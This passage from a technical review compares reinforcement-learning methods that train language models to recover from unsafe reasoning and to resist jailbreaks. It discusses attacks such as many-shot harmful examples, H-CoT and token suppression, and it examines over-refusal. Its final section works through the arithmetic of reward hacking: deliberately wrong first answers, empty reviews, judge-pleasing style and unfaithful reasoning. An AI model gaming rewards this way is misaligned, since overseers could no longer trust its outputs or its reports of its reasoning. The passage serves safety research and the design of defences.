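Every score is highest at λ = 0.3. Raising λ further mainly reduces general ability, with AdvGLUE dropping by 8.3 points between 0.3 and 0.8. Ma and colleagues write that 0.8 improves safety against GCG and DRA, but this is true only in comparison with λ = 0. Compared with 0.3, it is 2.9 points worse on GCG and worse on DRA by about one prompt in 520.

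They attribute the loss of general ability to a large reflection bonus, which they say strengthens the training signal on risky prompts. The arithmetic above suggests another cause. On ordinary instructions, where nearly all answers are harmless, a larger weight mainly increases the pressure to reflect, whether or not there is anything to correct. In the mixed group, raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.8 increases a recovery's advantage from +1.21 to +1.94 and lowers an immediate refusal's from +0.71 to +0.61. Running the ablation with the reflection reward switched off on harmless prompts would help separate the two explanations.

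For the run without SFT, Ma and colleagues instructed the model to give an initial answer, reflect on it, explore alternatives and then give a final answer, using the markers each time. Reinforcement learning then raised the model's defence against DRA from 10.0% to 87.9%, almost the same as SFT alone, and the model did better than SFT alone on WildChat. They call these safety gains moderate and conclude that SFT is essential. That conclusion is too strong for safety, because an instruction was enough to get training started and SFT added about 4.5 points on each of the three safety tests. The case for SFT is stronger on AdvGLUE, where the model trained without it fell below its original score.

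### How often the trained model reflects

If reflection beats plain refusal in most groups, the trained policy should reflect on harmful prompts even when it could have refused immediately. One of the robustness tests offers some evidence. It puts examples of a model complying with harmful requests into the prompt, to encourage the policy to follow suit:

| Harmful examples in the prompt | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
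|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model defends | 76% | 32% | 9% | 2% | 0% |
| REFLECTOR defends | 100% | 98% | 83% | 78% | 72% |
| Share of REFLECTOR's defences with a reflection | 85% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With no harmful examples, the untrained model handled 76% of the prompts safely, while REFLECTOR reflected on 85%. If both models faced the same prompts, at least 61% of the prompts were ones that the untrained model handled safely and REFLECTOR reflected on. Either those reflections had nothing to correct, or training had made the model start harmful answers that it would not have started before. Given how the reward is calculated, one would expect both.

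The evidence is inconclusive, because the SFT examples all contain reflections and could have produced the habit without any reward. Ma and colleagues do not report how often the model reflected between the two stages. They take the rise from 85% to 100% as a sign that the model relies more on correcting itself as attacks get stronger. That is possible, but the rate covers only successful defences. With 16 harmful examples, 28% of the answers were harmful, and the paper doesn't show whether the policy reflected in those answers.

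Another test blocked the marker that opens a reflection by setting its probability to zero whenever the model wrote an answer. The scores hardly moved:

| | WildChat | DRA | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker allowed | 81.20% | 92.31% | 68.29% |
| Marker blocked | 80.00% | 90.76% | 67.04% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that the model has internalised the correction and does not depend on the marker. The result does show that an attacker could not disable the defence just by suppressing one token. But without the marker, the model could still reflect in plain words, or it could refuse at once without reflecting. If it mostly refused at once, the reflections contribute little to its safety. Counting the reflections in answers produced with the marker blocked would show which it did more often.

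### Why the answers became shorter

One might expect a reward for reflection to make answers longer. They did become longer after SFT, but shorter again after reinforcement learning:

| Average per answer | Untrained | After SFT | After GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens on StrongREJECT | 296 | 392 | 303 |
| Steps on StrongREJECT | 7.3 | 11.5 | 8.0 |
| Tokens on GSM8K | 228 | 251 | 237 |

Ma and colleagues take this to mean that the model has internalised reflection and no longer needs much extra computation for it. That helps anyone running the model, and the figures are also evidence against the worry that the policy would pad its answers with more and more reflection.

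Shorter answers are consistent with the prediction that the policy would reflect too often. The reward adds λ once per rollout, regardless of the reflection's length. A policy can therefore earn it with a short, routine reflection after a short draft, so its answers will get shorter.

Other changes could have the same effect. Complying with a harmful request usually takes more words than declining it, and the StrongREJECT score rose sharply between SFT and the end of training, so the policy was probably declining more often. If the program divided each answer's contribution by its length, as GRPO does, training would also have favoured short answers among the successful ones. The averages cannot distinguish these explanations because they combine the draft, the reflection and the final answer. Ma and colleagues used a judge that already assessed each draft, so they could publish how often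 a reflection followed a harmful draft, and how long those drafts were, without new training.

### Changing the teacher and the judges

Because GPT-OSS-120B supplied the reward and also helped to score the tests, the policy might have learned what that judge accepts without becoming safer. Ma and colleagues gave the saved answers to other judges to check this:

| Judge | Direct attacks defended | Indirect attacks defended | Disagreement with GPT-OSS-120B |
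|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.8% | 94.6% | – |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 98.5% | 97.5% | 3.5% |
| RISE-Judge-Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0% | 98.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.1% | 99.2% | 6.6% |

The judge used in training was the strictest. This is reassuring, because a policy that had learned to exploit that judge should have scored higher with it than with the others. However, the other three judges are much smaller models and may miss more harm, which weakens the check. Human annotators or a stronger judge would be more convincing. Ma and colleagues also used the larger Qwen2.5-32B on two checkpoints from training, where scores rose from 0.679 to 0.698 and from 0.686 to 0.711. They do not explain which test these scores come from or why the scores are so far below the other results.

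A separate experiment tested new models trained with a different teacher or source of rewards. With GPT-3.5-turbo instead of GPT-5 as the teacher, the defence success rate against DRA fell only from 92.3% to 90.9%. With the guard model Qwen-Guard as the source of rewards, it fell to 89.4%, and AdvGLUE dropped from 68.3% to 65.2%. The method evidently does not need the strongest available teacher. This fits the training set, where each reflection has one sentence on what went wrong and another on what to do instead.

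### Gains in maths and other general tasks

REFLECTOR also improved the Llama model's general scores:

| Test | Untrained | After SFT | After GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 44.25% | 45.14% | 45.20% |
| GSM8K | 84.50% | 88.20% | 90.15% |
| SimpleQA | 2.52% | 4.21% | 6.45% |
| AdvGLUE | 58.33% | 59.62% | 68.29% |

The scores in the table imply a gain of 5.65 points on GSM8K, which matches the figure in the results section. The abstract, also published on the ICML website, gives 5.85, but the difference is trivial. *STAIR* measured the same untrained model at 85.60%, and using that score as the baseline would reduce the gain to 4.55 points.

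Ma and colleagues suggest that the policy learned a general habit of checking its current step against the task and revising it. In their examples, it identifies a given number as referring to the students without a computer, or puts off choosing an option until it has done the sums. If so, scores should improve most on tests that require several steps, and the small gain on MMLU-Pro is consistent with that.

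Two details complicate the explanation. The evaluation lists GSM8K as multiple choice, although its questions normally require a number, and in one example the untrained model answers with only a letter. Part of the gain may therefore come from working through the problem before choosing. The appendix also includes a version of the judge's instructions for maths and describes the main reward as one for "safety/correctness", although the listed training data includes no maths. If the model did train on some maths problems, the improvement would be less surprising.

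### Over-refusal

The published rewards do not discourage the model from refusing harmless requests. A refusal counts as harmless and earns a total reward of 1.3 if a reflection precedes it. Ma and colleagues even count meaningless output, such as a row of symbols, as safe. A test for over-refusal is therefore particularly important for this method, and their 100% on XSTest could be mistaken for the result of one.

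*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) combines 250 harmless prompts to measure over-refusal with 200 unsafe prompts to expose models that pass by complying with everything. In one early test, Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts, including questions about video games. Röttger and colleagues warn that the unsafe prompts are not a comprehensive test of safety.

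REFLECTOR's evaluation used 200 XSTest prompts, scored by defence success rate. This matches XSTest's unsafe part, which *STAIR* also used. A model that refused every request would also score 100%, and Ma and colleagues reported no test of over-refusal.

Their good scores on maths and general knowledge don't rule out over-refusal of harmless prompts, because those questions look nothing like harmful requests. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports tests of two defences that add safety text to the prompt, using LLaDA, a language model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. With either defence, LLaDA refused fewer than 1% of questions in science, maths and programming, but its refusal rate on XSTest's harmless prompts rose from 12.2% without a defence to 20.6% with one and 28.3% with the other.

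## Other ways to train recovery from unsafe reasoning

A policy learns to recover from unsafe reasoning by practising from unsafe starting points. REFLECTOR takes these starting points from jailbroken answers and adds a reward for reflecting on them. Other designs use the policy's own latest mistakes or a larger model's examples, and most do not reward reflection separately.

### Self-ReSET

*Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) is for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. It collects unsafe reasoning from the policy during training and has the policy continue from it. Four of the researchers had also worked on AlphaAlign, the method that searches for refusal phrases.

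The policy first responds to ordinary training prompts. Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard model, then labels the reasoning in each rollout token by token. If it labels two tokens in a row as unsafe or controversial, the program cuts the reasoning at the first flagged token. It stores the prompt and the reasoning before the cut, called the prefix, in a buffer. The buffer holds 256 prefixes and discards the oldest when full, so its contents reflect the policy's current mistakes.

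Whenever the buffer contains prefixes, the program draws from it before using ordinary prompts. The policy generates a group of 16 rollouts from each prefix. The program does not search these rollouts for new prefixes, because those prefixes could accumulate mistakes.

The reward depends only on the prompt $x$ and the final answer $y$:

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \text{ is harmful and } y \text{ is safe} \\ 1 & \text{if } x \text{ is harmless and } y \text{ is safe and not a refusal} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

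A reflection receives no reward by itself. The update uses GRPO's advantages with several of DAPO's changes: it raises the upper clipping limit, removes the KL penalty and excludes groups whose responses all receive the same reward.

Starting rollouts from an unsafe prefix gives the policy far more recoveries to learn from. Suppose the policy begins to reason unsafely in 10% of full rollouts on some prompt and recovers in 5% of those rollouts. One full rollout in 200 contains a recovery, so only 8% of groups of 16 contain at least one. If all 16 rollouts continue from an unsafe prefix instead, 56% of groups contain at least one recovery.

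### How the starting point changes the incentive to err

All 16 continuations share the same prefix. If four recover, their tokens get an advantage of +1.73 and the tokens of the other twelve get −0.58. The update covers only the tokens after the prefix, so a successful recovery never reinforces the mistake in the prefix. In REFLECTOR, by contrast, the harmful draft gets the same advantage as the recovery.

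Self-ReSET also trains on full rollouts from ordinary prompts, where credit still covers everything the policy generated. A rollout that errs and recovers earns a reward of 1, the same as one that was safe throughout. Let $s$ be the chance that a safe start ends safely and $r$ the chance that an unsafe start does. An unsafe start then earns $s - r$ less reward on average than a safe one. With $s = 0.98$, the difference is 0.88 if the policy recovers 10% of the time and 0.08 if it recovers 90%.

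As recovery improves, training discourages mistakes less, but it doesn't encourage them unless $r$ exceeds $s$. A reflection bonus can encourage them. Under REFLECTOR's reward with λ = 0.3, an unsafe start followed by a reflection that succeeds 90% of the time earns 1.14 on average, compared with 0.98 for a safe start without a reflection.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often flagged reasoning still led to a safe answer, and this recovery rate rose substantially. The rate excludes rollouts that the guard did not flag, so it does not measure whether unsafe starts became rarer or more common. In one published example, the trained model drifts before it recovers. Asked how to deceive a breathalyser, it calls the request "a bit concerning", speculates that the user may be a student, then decides that the request looks like a trick question and refuses.

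### Results of Self-ReSET

The experiments trained three reasoning models on 1,500 harmful and 1,500 harmless prompts, none of them jailbreaks. The baselines included plain DAPO with the same reward and SFT on STAR-1, a dataset of about 1,000 harmful prompts with safe reasoning and 915 harmless examples.

The closest baseline was RECAP, which also starts reinforcement learning from flawed reasoning but uses fixed prefixes written in advance. Its code was not public, so Zhang and colleagues wrote their own version, with prefixes of 500 tokens from the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation. The table gives the defence success rate averaged over four sets of jailbreaks, with the share of harmless XSTest prompts refused in brackets:

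| Model | Untrained | SFT on STAR-1 | DAPO | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distillation, 7B | 47.1% (8.8%) | 77.4% (26.4%) | 74.9% (4.8%) | 78.3% (6.0%) | 90.6% (3.6%) |
| DeepSeek distillation, 8B | 49.0% (3.6%) | 82.6% (14.8%) | 86.3% (8.8%) | 91.1% (5.6%) | 94.4% (1.6%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.9% (1.2%) | 83.9% (12.4%) | 81.6% (1.5%) | 80.2% (3.8%) | 91.9% (3.6%) |

Self-ReSET's advantage is in resisting jailbreaks. On HarmBench's openly harmful requests, the 7-billion-parameter model defended successfully 85.1% of the time, compared with 86.1% with DAPO and 92.4% with STAR-1. Self-ReSET raised maths scores on AIME 2024 by one to three points over the untrained models' and changed those on AIME 2025 by no more than a point.

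A more direct test of recovery made each model continue from its own unsafe reasoning. These are the shares of safe outcomes after the first 50 tokens of that reasoning and after all of it:

| Model | DAPO | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distillation, 7B | 31.3% → 11.5% | 38.9% → 14.5% | 74.8% → 39.7% |
| DeepSeek distillation, 8B | 52.8% → 22.0% | 72.4% → 40.7% | 82.1% → 63.4% |
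| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% → 40.6% | 60.4% → 40.6% | 87.7% → 81.1% |

Recovery is stable at any depth only for Qwen3-8B, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as stable without this qualification. The smallest model recovers about half as often from complete unsafe reasoning as from its first 50 tokens. They also tested the two distillations on H-CoT, an attack that supplies reasoning in which the request gradually comes to look harmless. Self-ReSET defended against 23.5% of these attacks on one distillation and 37% on the other, so most still succeeded. No other method defended against more than 10.5%.

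Qwen3Guard models provided the training rewards, whereas the tests used Llama-Guard-3 to assess safety and GPT-4o to assess refusals. The gains are therefore unlikely to come only from learning to score well with Qwen3Guard.

### Why it beats fixed prefixes

Zhang and colleagues attribute Self-ReSET's lead over RECAP to training on the policy's own errors, since fixed prefixes from outside differ from what the policy would write. Their results only partly support this. RECAP's prefixes came from the 7-billion-parameter distillation, so for that model they were its own errors from before training, yet Self-ReSET led by 12 points. For the 8-billion-parameter distillation, the prefixes came from a different model, and the lead was only 3 points. If prefixes from another model were RECAP's main weakness, one would expect the larger lead on the 8-billion-parameter distillation.

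Refreshing the prefixes as the policy changes may matter more than their source. Prefix length may also matter more than source, because Self-ReSET cuts the reasoning at the first sign of harm, where recovery is easier to learn. Running Self-ReSET with a buffer that stops updating would help separate these explanations.

The amount of training may also have differed. The two reinforcement-learning baselines made six passes over the prompts, while Self-ReSET made three and added replayed prefixes. For the same reason, the finding that Self-ReSET needs fewer source prompts than DAPO does not show that it needs less computation. A typical run on a model of this size took about 150 hours of H100 GPU time.

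The guard model is less reliable than its precision suggests. On 2,935 pieces of unfinished reasoning, 94.2% of those it flagged were unsafe, with GPT-4o's verdicts as the reference. But the published error counts imply that about 88% of the sample was unsafe, and that the guard missed about 35% of the unsafe pieces and flagged about 30% of the safe ones. As the policy becomes safer, false alarms should therefore make up more of the buffer. These do little damage, since continuing safe reasoning is ordinary practice, but the policy never replays the errors that the guard misses.

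### Teaching a reflective style first

Self-ReSET has no SFT stage, so it depends on the policy sometimes recovering by itself. Several other designs teach the model to reflect before optimising the policy.

In *Thinking Twice Makes Large Language Models Safer and More Helpful*, Mou, Luo and colleagues (2026) first guided unaligned base models to reason about safety and reflect. This alone defended well against jailbreaks and preserved the quality of answers. Their method, SaRO, trains this behaviour into the model in two stages. A warm-up teaches the style of reasoning, and a second stage encourages reflection and correction within it. They report that SaRO balances safety and helpfulness better than earlier reasoning-based methods.

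Zhang and colleagues list SaRO's 2025 preprint among the methods that use direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of better and worse answers without sampling new rollouts. Unlike Self-ReSET, a DPO version of SaRO would therefore not keep up with the policy's mistakes as they change.

*Self-Reflection Improves Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (Huang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a special token that lets the model begin a reflection at any point and recover from harmful output. The paper presents the method as an addition to standard post-training, not as a form of GRPO. HCR, its measure of harmful output, fell from 13.8% to 4.1%. Safety also improved under several attacks, including one designed against this mechanism. That test matters because an attacker who controls how the model samples its tokens could try to suppress the reflection token.

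### Think-Reflect-Revise

Weng, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Think-Reflect-Revise*, train models that handle images and text to write a first answer, check it against a safety policy and write a revised answer. Only the revised answer goes to the user. They first fine-tune the model on 5,000 examples written by a larger Qwen model, in which reflections on safety follow written rules that GPT-5 drafted for each type of harm. They then apply GRPO for 40 steps with the reward

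$$R = R_{\text{safety}} + R_{\text{general}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

On safety prompts, a safe first answer earns 0.3 and a safe revised answer earns 1. On general prompts, accurate answers earn the same amounts, the revised answer earns up to 1 more for helpfulness, and a bare refusal earns nothing. Any rollout with all the sections in order earns the format reward. This makes reflection compulsory, but the reward is the same whether or not the reflection changes anything.

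A rollout that recovers from an unsafe first answer thus earns 1, while one that is safe throughout earns 1.3. REFLECTOR ranks the recovering rollout higher if the safe one contains no reflection. When all the revised answers in a group are safe, the rollouts' rewards differ only by the 0.3. GRPO's normalisation enlarges this difference, which is useful here because it favours safe first answers.

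This training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average share of safe answers on five tests from 42.8% to 87.7%. The largest gain was on MML-Mirror, an attack that hides a harmful request in a mirrored image, where the share rose from 6.5% to 97.0%. For this attack, Weng and colleagues also compared the answers before and after reflection, which Ma and colleagues did not do for REFLECTOR. Fewer than 40% of first answers were safe, compared with over 90% of revised ones, which is good evidence that the reflections correct unsafe drafts.

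Most of the ability to recover from unsafe reasoning came from SFT. On MML-Mirror, SFT alone reached 90.5%, GRPO alone 59.5%, and the two together 97.0%. The reward for safe first answers also had a limited effect, since most first answers to this attack were still unsafe.

The second answer lengthens responses on MML-Mirror to 1,380 tokens, compared with 492 for the untrained model. Scores on general benchmarks hardly changed, but these are mostly science and maths questions, so they are a poor test of over-refusal.

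### SaFeR-VLM

*SaFeR-VLM* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge to decide when the policy reflects. The policy generates five answers to each image-and-text prompt. When the judge finds an answer unsafe, the program prompts the policy to explain what was wrong, then to answer again with the unsafe answer and the explanation in its context.

In SaFeR-VLM, GRPO trains on first answers that were safe. When the first answer was unsafe, GRPO trains on the reflection and the corrected answer, and the unsafe answer serves only as context and gets no advantage. A good correction therefore cannot reinforce the mistake that led to it, which is also true in Self-ReSET. However, SaFeR-VLM does not directly penalise the mistake, while Self-ReSET does when a full rollout ends unsafely.

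The reward is the sum of a format score and the judge's scores for the reasoning and the answer. The same scale applies to corrected answers and all others, so reflection earns no bonus. Reflection still helps when every answer in a group is unsafe, because the five corrections can earn different scores and so provide a training signal.

Yi and colleagues added the parts one at a time to Qwen2.5-VL-3B and averaged the results over six benchmarks:

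| Version | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.8% | 48.3% |
| Reward for the answer | 58.6% | 71.2% |
| Rewards for the answer and the reasoning | 63.8% | 75.2% |
| Both rewards, with reflection and correction | 70.2% | 79.0% |

The rewards account for most of the improvement in safety, and reflection adds 6.3 points. Some of those points may come from extra sampling, since every unsafe answer leads to two more pieces of text.

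### SafeGRPO

SafeGRPO tries to prevent unsafe answers, not to recover from them. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGRPO*, have the policy label the image, the text and the combination of the two as safe or unsafe before it answers. A harmless picture and a harmless question can be dangerous together, so the combined label matters most. The reward is

$$R = F\,(0.5\,R_{\text{tag}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{behaviour}})$$

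The format gate $F$ is 1 if all the labels and the answer appear in the right order and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{tag}}$ and $R_{\text{behaviour}}$ are both 0 when the combined label is wrong. When it is right, $R_{\text{tag}}$ is 0.5 plus 0.25 for each of the other two labels that is correct, and $R_{\text{behaviour}}$ is 1 if the policy refuses an unsafe request or answers a safe one.

A rollout with three correct labels and the wrong action earns 0.5. One that refuses a harmful request after labelling the combination safe earns 0, so the policy gets no credit for a refusal that contradicts its reasoning. The reference labels come from GPT-5. A program detects refusals by searching for words such as "sorry" and "unsafe", so, like AlphaAlign, it mistakes some helpful answers for refusals.

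Training Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking with GRPO, using eight rollouts per prompt, raised its average safety score on three jailbreak tests from 89.3 to 99.0 out of 100. The trained model refused 20% of harmless requests on MOSSBench, a test of over-refusal, compared with 21% before training. Two SFT baselines refused 64% and 95%. Using only the label reward or only the behaviour reward gave lower safety scores than using both.

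### The case for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning costs more than SFT, so it needs to achieve something that SFT does not. Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, compared the two on reasoning models. They used REINFORCE++, which has no value model but, unlike GRPO, normalises advantages over the whole batch instead of within a group. A general reward model scored the reasoning and the answer together, with no separate reward for reflection. The prompts came from STAR-1, so the comparison with SFT on STAR-1 holds the prompts constant:

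| Model | Training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distillation, 7B | None | 0.37 | 0.26 | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| DeepSeek distillation, 7B | SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 42.6% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek distillation, 7B | SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 46.9% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek distillation, 7B | REINFORCE++ | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.5% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.73 | 0.40 | 74.2% | 59.5% |
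| Qwen3-8B | SFT on SafeChain | 0.49 | 0.29 | 67.6% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | SFT on STAR-1 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 74.7% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | REINFORCE++ | 0.81 | 0.58 | 75.2% | 58.3% |

AttaQ and AIR-Bench are safety tests on which safer models score higher. SafeChain, a larger dataset of safe reasoning, helped neither model and made Qwen3-8B much less safe. STAR-1 worked well on the DeepSeek distillation but raised the score of IBM's Granite, which has a different architecture, by only 0.02. Jia and colleagues suggest that STAR-1 suits DeepSeek's models because its reasoning came from DeepSeek-R1.

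They conclude that reinforcement learning gives steadier safety gains. The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests, because they tried several datasets for SFT but only STAR-1's prompts for reinforcement learning. Compared with SFT on the same prompts, reinforcement learning gains 0.02 to 0.03 on AttaQ and 0.07 on AIR-Bench. AIR-Bench counts refusals, so a model that refuses too much would also score well. The tests also include no targeted jailbreaks.

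Jia and colleagues also studied how certain the models are at words that often begin a reflection, such as "wait" and "alternatively". They fed the same text, written by the untrained DeepSeek distillation, to each version of the model and measured the entropy of its predictions:

$$H_t = -\sum_j p_{t,j}\log_2 p_{t,j}$$

Here $p_{t,j}$ is the probability of token $j$ at position $t$. An entropy of 3 bits corresponds to a choice among eight equally likely tokens, and 0 to complete certainty.

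| Text | Untrained | SFT | REINFORCE++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts (AttaQ) | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Maths problems (AIME 2024) | 3.12 | 2.73 | 3.00 |

They interpret this as reinforcement learning suppressing unsafe exploration while preserving the model's ability to consider alternatives in maths. The claim about maths is plausible and fits the AIME scores. The claim about safety is less convincing, because low entropy only means that the model puts most of its probability on a few next tokens, and those could begin a harmful step. Every version also read the same text, so the measurement doesn't show how often the trained models reflect when they write their own.

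### The case for self-generated examples

Lee and colleagues reach a less favourable view of reinforcement learning with THINKSAFE, whose safe references Beacon also uses. They fine-tune a model on its own filtered answers and argue that this changes it less than a teacher's answers would. Let $\alpha$ be the share of the model's answers to a prompt that the safety filter accepts, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{+}$ the model's distribution over just those answers. For any distribution $q$ of accepted training answers,

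$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\log\alpha + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{+})$$

The first term is unavoidable, and the second is zero only if the training answers have the same distribution as the model's own accepted answers. A teacher that writes differently increases the second term, as does THINKSAFE's instruction to refuse harmful prompts. Lee and colleagues therefore prove only that their data stays closer to the model than a teacher's under a certain condition, and they note that closeness alone does not determine performance.

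On Qwen3-0.6B, THINKSAFE lowered the average of three harmful-answer rates and the over-refusal rate from 48.2% to 29.7%, compared with 41.9% for SFT on STAR-1. Reasoning accuracy fell from 45.0% to 44.0%. Lee and colleagues also trained this model with GRPO. THINKSAFE produced a safer model with similar reasoning accuracy in about a seventh of the time, including data generation.

### Why the two results differ

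The two teams tested different kinds of SFT, so they disagree less than it appears. Jia and colleagues used reasoning that other models had written. Lee and colleagues also found such data unreliable. In their tests, SafeChain raised Qwen3-1.7B's rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT from 36.1% to 57.5%. Neither result shows that reinforcement learning beats SFT on a model's own filtered answers at 7 or 8 billion parameters.

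The models and algorithms differ too. The comparison with GRPO used a 0.6-billion-parameter model that initially gave harmful answers to 68% of HarmBench prompts. If the reward was a yes-or-no verdict, many groups of answers would have been entirely unsafe and given GRPO no signal. THINKSAFE avoids this by telling the model to refuse while it generates the data. REINFORCE++ also avoids it because it compares rewards across prompts and its reward model gives graded scores.

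Chen and colleagues' experiments help to reconcile the findings. SFT on THINKSAFE's references gave a lower safety error than plain GRPO on the Qwen3 models but a higher one on the DeepSeek distillations. This may be because Qwen3 models can already refuse well when told that a prompt is harmful, so their own answers make good training data.

Self-ReSET's baselines provide the other evidence. Plain DAPO defended against jailbreaks about as well as SFT on STAR-1, doing slightly worse on two models and better on the third. It also refused fewer harmless prompts on all three. On Qwen3-8B, DAPO kept the AIME 2024 score at 60.0%, while SFT lowered it to 46.0%. Jia and colleagues found no such loss from SFT with the same dataset and model, probably because they used half the learning rate and batches of 256 examples instead of 16.

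Reinforcement learning's advantage over SFT on a teacher's reasoning is clearer in avoiding over-refusal than in safety. On two of Self-ReSET's three models, its choice of starting points affected safety more than the choice between SFT and plain DAPO did.

### Starting points, rewards and algorithms

| Design | Algorithm | Unsafe starting point | What training rewards or favours | Role of reflection |
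|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-ReSET | GRPO with DAPO's changes | The policy's own recent reasoning, cut at the first flagged token | A safe answer, and no refusal of harmless prompts | Optional, with no reward of its own |
| SaRO | DPO in the 2025 preprint | Examples prepared in advance | Reasoning that reflects and corrects itself | Taught first, then encouraged directly |
| Self-reflection token | Standard post-training | Harmful text in the model's own output | Depends on the post-training method | A special token begins it |
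| Think-Reflect-Revise | SFT, then GRPO | The policy's first answer | Safe first and revised answers, general quality and format | Compulsory under the format reward |
| SaFeR-VLM | GRPO | Answers that the judge finds unsafe | Quality of reasoning and answer, and format | Prompted after an unsafe answer, with no bonus |
| SafeGRPO | GRPO | None | Correct risk labels and matching behaviour, behind a format gate | None, since labels come before the answer |
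| *Beyond SFT* | REINFORCE++ | None supplied | A reward model's score for the whole response | Optional, with no reward of its own |
| THINKSAFE | SFT | None | Imitation of the model's own filtered answers | No separate role |

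## How reflection rewards can be gamed, and how to detect it

A policy can earn a reward for self-correction without making any useful correction. It can get its first answer wrong on purpose so that it has something to repair, add reviews that never change anything, write in whatever style its judge overrates, or write reasoning to please the grader that no longer reflects how it reached its answer. Researchers have seen some of these exploits in training. Others are only inferred from the reward formulas, which show what a policy could gain but not whether it would learn the exploit in training.

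### Getting the first answer wrong on purpose

SCoRe's bonus, $\alpha(r_2-r_1)$, goes only to the tokens of the second attempt. GRPO normally gives the whole rollout one advantage, so a developer who moves the bonus into GRPO without splitting the credit rewards both attempts for the total:

$$R = r_1 + r_2 + \alpha(r_2-r_1) = (1-\alpha)\,r_1 + (1+\alpha)\,r_2$$

A wrong answer followed by a right one then earns $1+\alpha$, while two right answers earn 2. When $\alpha$ is above 1, the coefficient of $r_1$ is negative, so a right first answer lowers the total reward. SCoRe uses $\alpha = 10$, so correcting a wrong first answer earns 11.

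Suppose four of eight rollouts are right both before and after reflection, two correct a wrong first answer, and two are wrong both times. GRPO gives the corrected rollouts an advantage of +1.70 and the ones that stay wrong −0.88. The four that were right both times get −0.41, so training discourages the best answers in the group.

Whether errors pay on average depends on how often the policy repairs them. Let $h$ be the chance that the second attempt is right after a right first answer, and $q$ the chance that it is right after a wrong one. A wrong first answer earns more when

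$$h - q < \frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha+1}$$

For $\alpha = 10$ the limit is 0.82. Kumar and colleagues' results for SCoRe illustrate the possible size of this incentive, although they credited the attempts separately and so did not create it. On MATH, their trained model kept 97.7% of its right answers and repaired 14.5% of its wrong ones. With credit for the whole rollout, the average reward would have been 1.74 for rollouts with a right first answer and 1.60 for those with a wrong one. On the programming tasks, where the model repaired 32% of its errors, the averages would have been 1.37 and 3.51.

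These averages come from different problems, since the model errs mostly on hard ones. If the policy inserted errors into its solutions to problems it could easily solve, it could correct nearly all of them, and the exploit would increase its expected reward for almost any $\alpha$ above 1.

The limit on $\alpha$ rises to $1/\gamma$ if the first attempt receives only a share $\gamma$ of the second attempt's reward. Above that limit, the policy gains reward by making an error it is certain to repair. In the test where Kumar and colleagues passed back 80% of the later reward, they set $\alpha$ to 1, below the limit of 1.25, so this exploit cannot explain why their policy stopped correcting itself in that run.

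### Removing the reward for errors

SCoRe removes the incentive to make errors in the first attempt by crediting that attempt separately, so an error there always lowers the policy's reward. To credit the first answer separately within a single rollout, the program has to find where that answer ends and the reflection begins, which is one practical use for special markers.

Another remedy keeps trajectory-level credit but also pays a bonus of $\alpha r_1$ at the first attempt. The two bonuses then add up to $\alpha r_1 + \alpha(r_2-r_1) = \alpha r_2$, and the first answer drops out of the sum. For $\alpha = 10$, the total rewards are:

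| First attempt | Second attempt | Bonus at the second attempt only | Bonus at both attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 11 | 11 |
| Right | Right | 2 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | −9 | 1 |

With either bonus, a right second attempt earns 11 more than a wrong one, so the incentive to correct is the same. Only the value of a right first answer changes, from −9 to +1. The +1 is small compared with 11, but if every rollout in a group ends with a right answer, it is the only remaining difference in reward, and GRPO's normalisation enlarges it.

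The remedy is closely related to potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Their method assigns a number, the potential, to every state and adds each change in potential to the reward. Without discounting, the changes add up to the final potential minus the initial one, whatever happens in between. If those two values are the same in every episode, the total reward shifts by a constant and the best policy stays the same.

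Here the potential is zero before the first attempt and $\alpha$ times the correctness of the latest answer after that. SCoRe's bonus includes only the second change in potential. A bonus that included both changes still wouldn't be strictly neutral, because the final potential is $\alpha r_2$, which depends on the last answer. It would put more weight on ending with a right answer, which is what the developer wants. A strictly neutral version would subtract $\alpha r_2$ at the end, and it would have no effect under trajectory-level credit.

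Under trajectory-level credit, a reward that ranks a repaired answer above one that was right from the start also reinforces errors. Developers can either give up that ranking or credit the error and the repair separately.

### Self-Disagreement

Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, report seeing the first-answer exploit in their own code. Their method, Self-Disagreement, trains a model to judge whether an objection to its answer is sound. The policy first answers a question. In a separate context, without seeing the reference answer, it then argues against its own answer, whether right or wrong. Finally, it returns to its first role, judges whether the objection's answer is correct, and gives a final answer.

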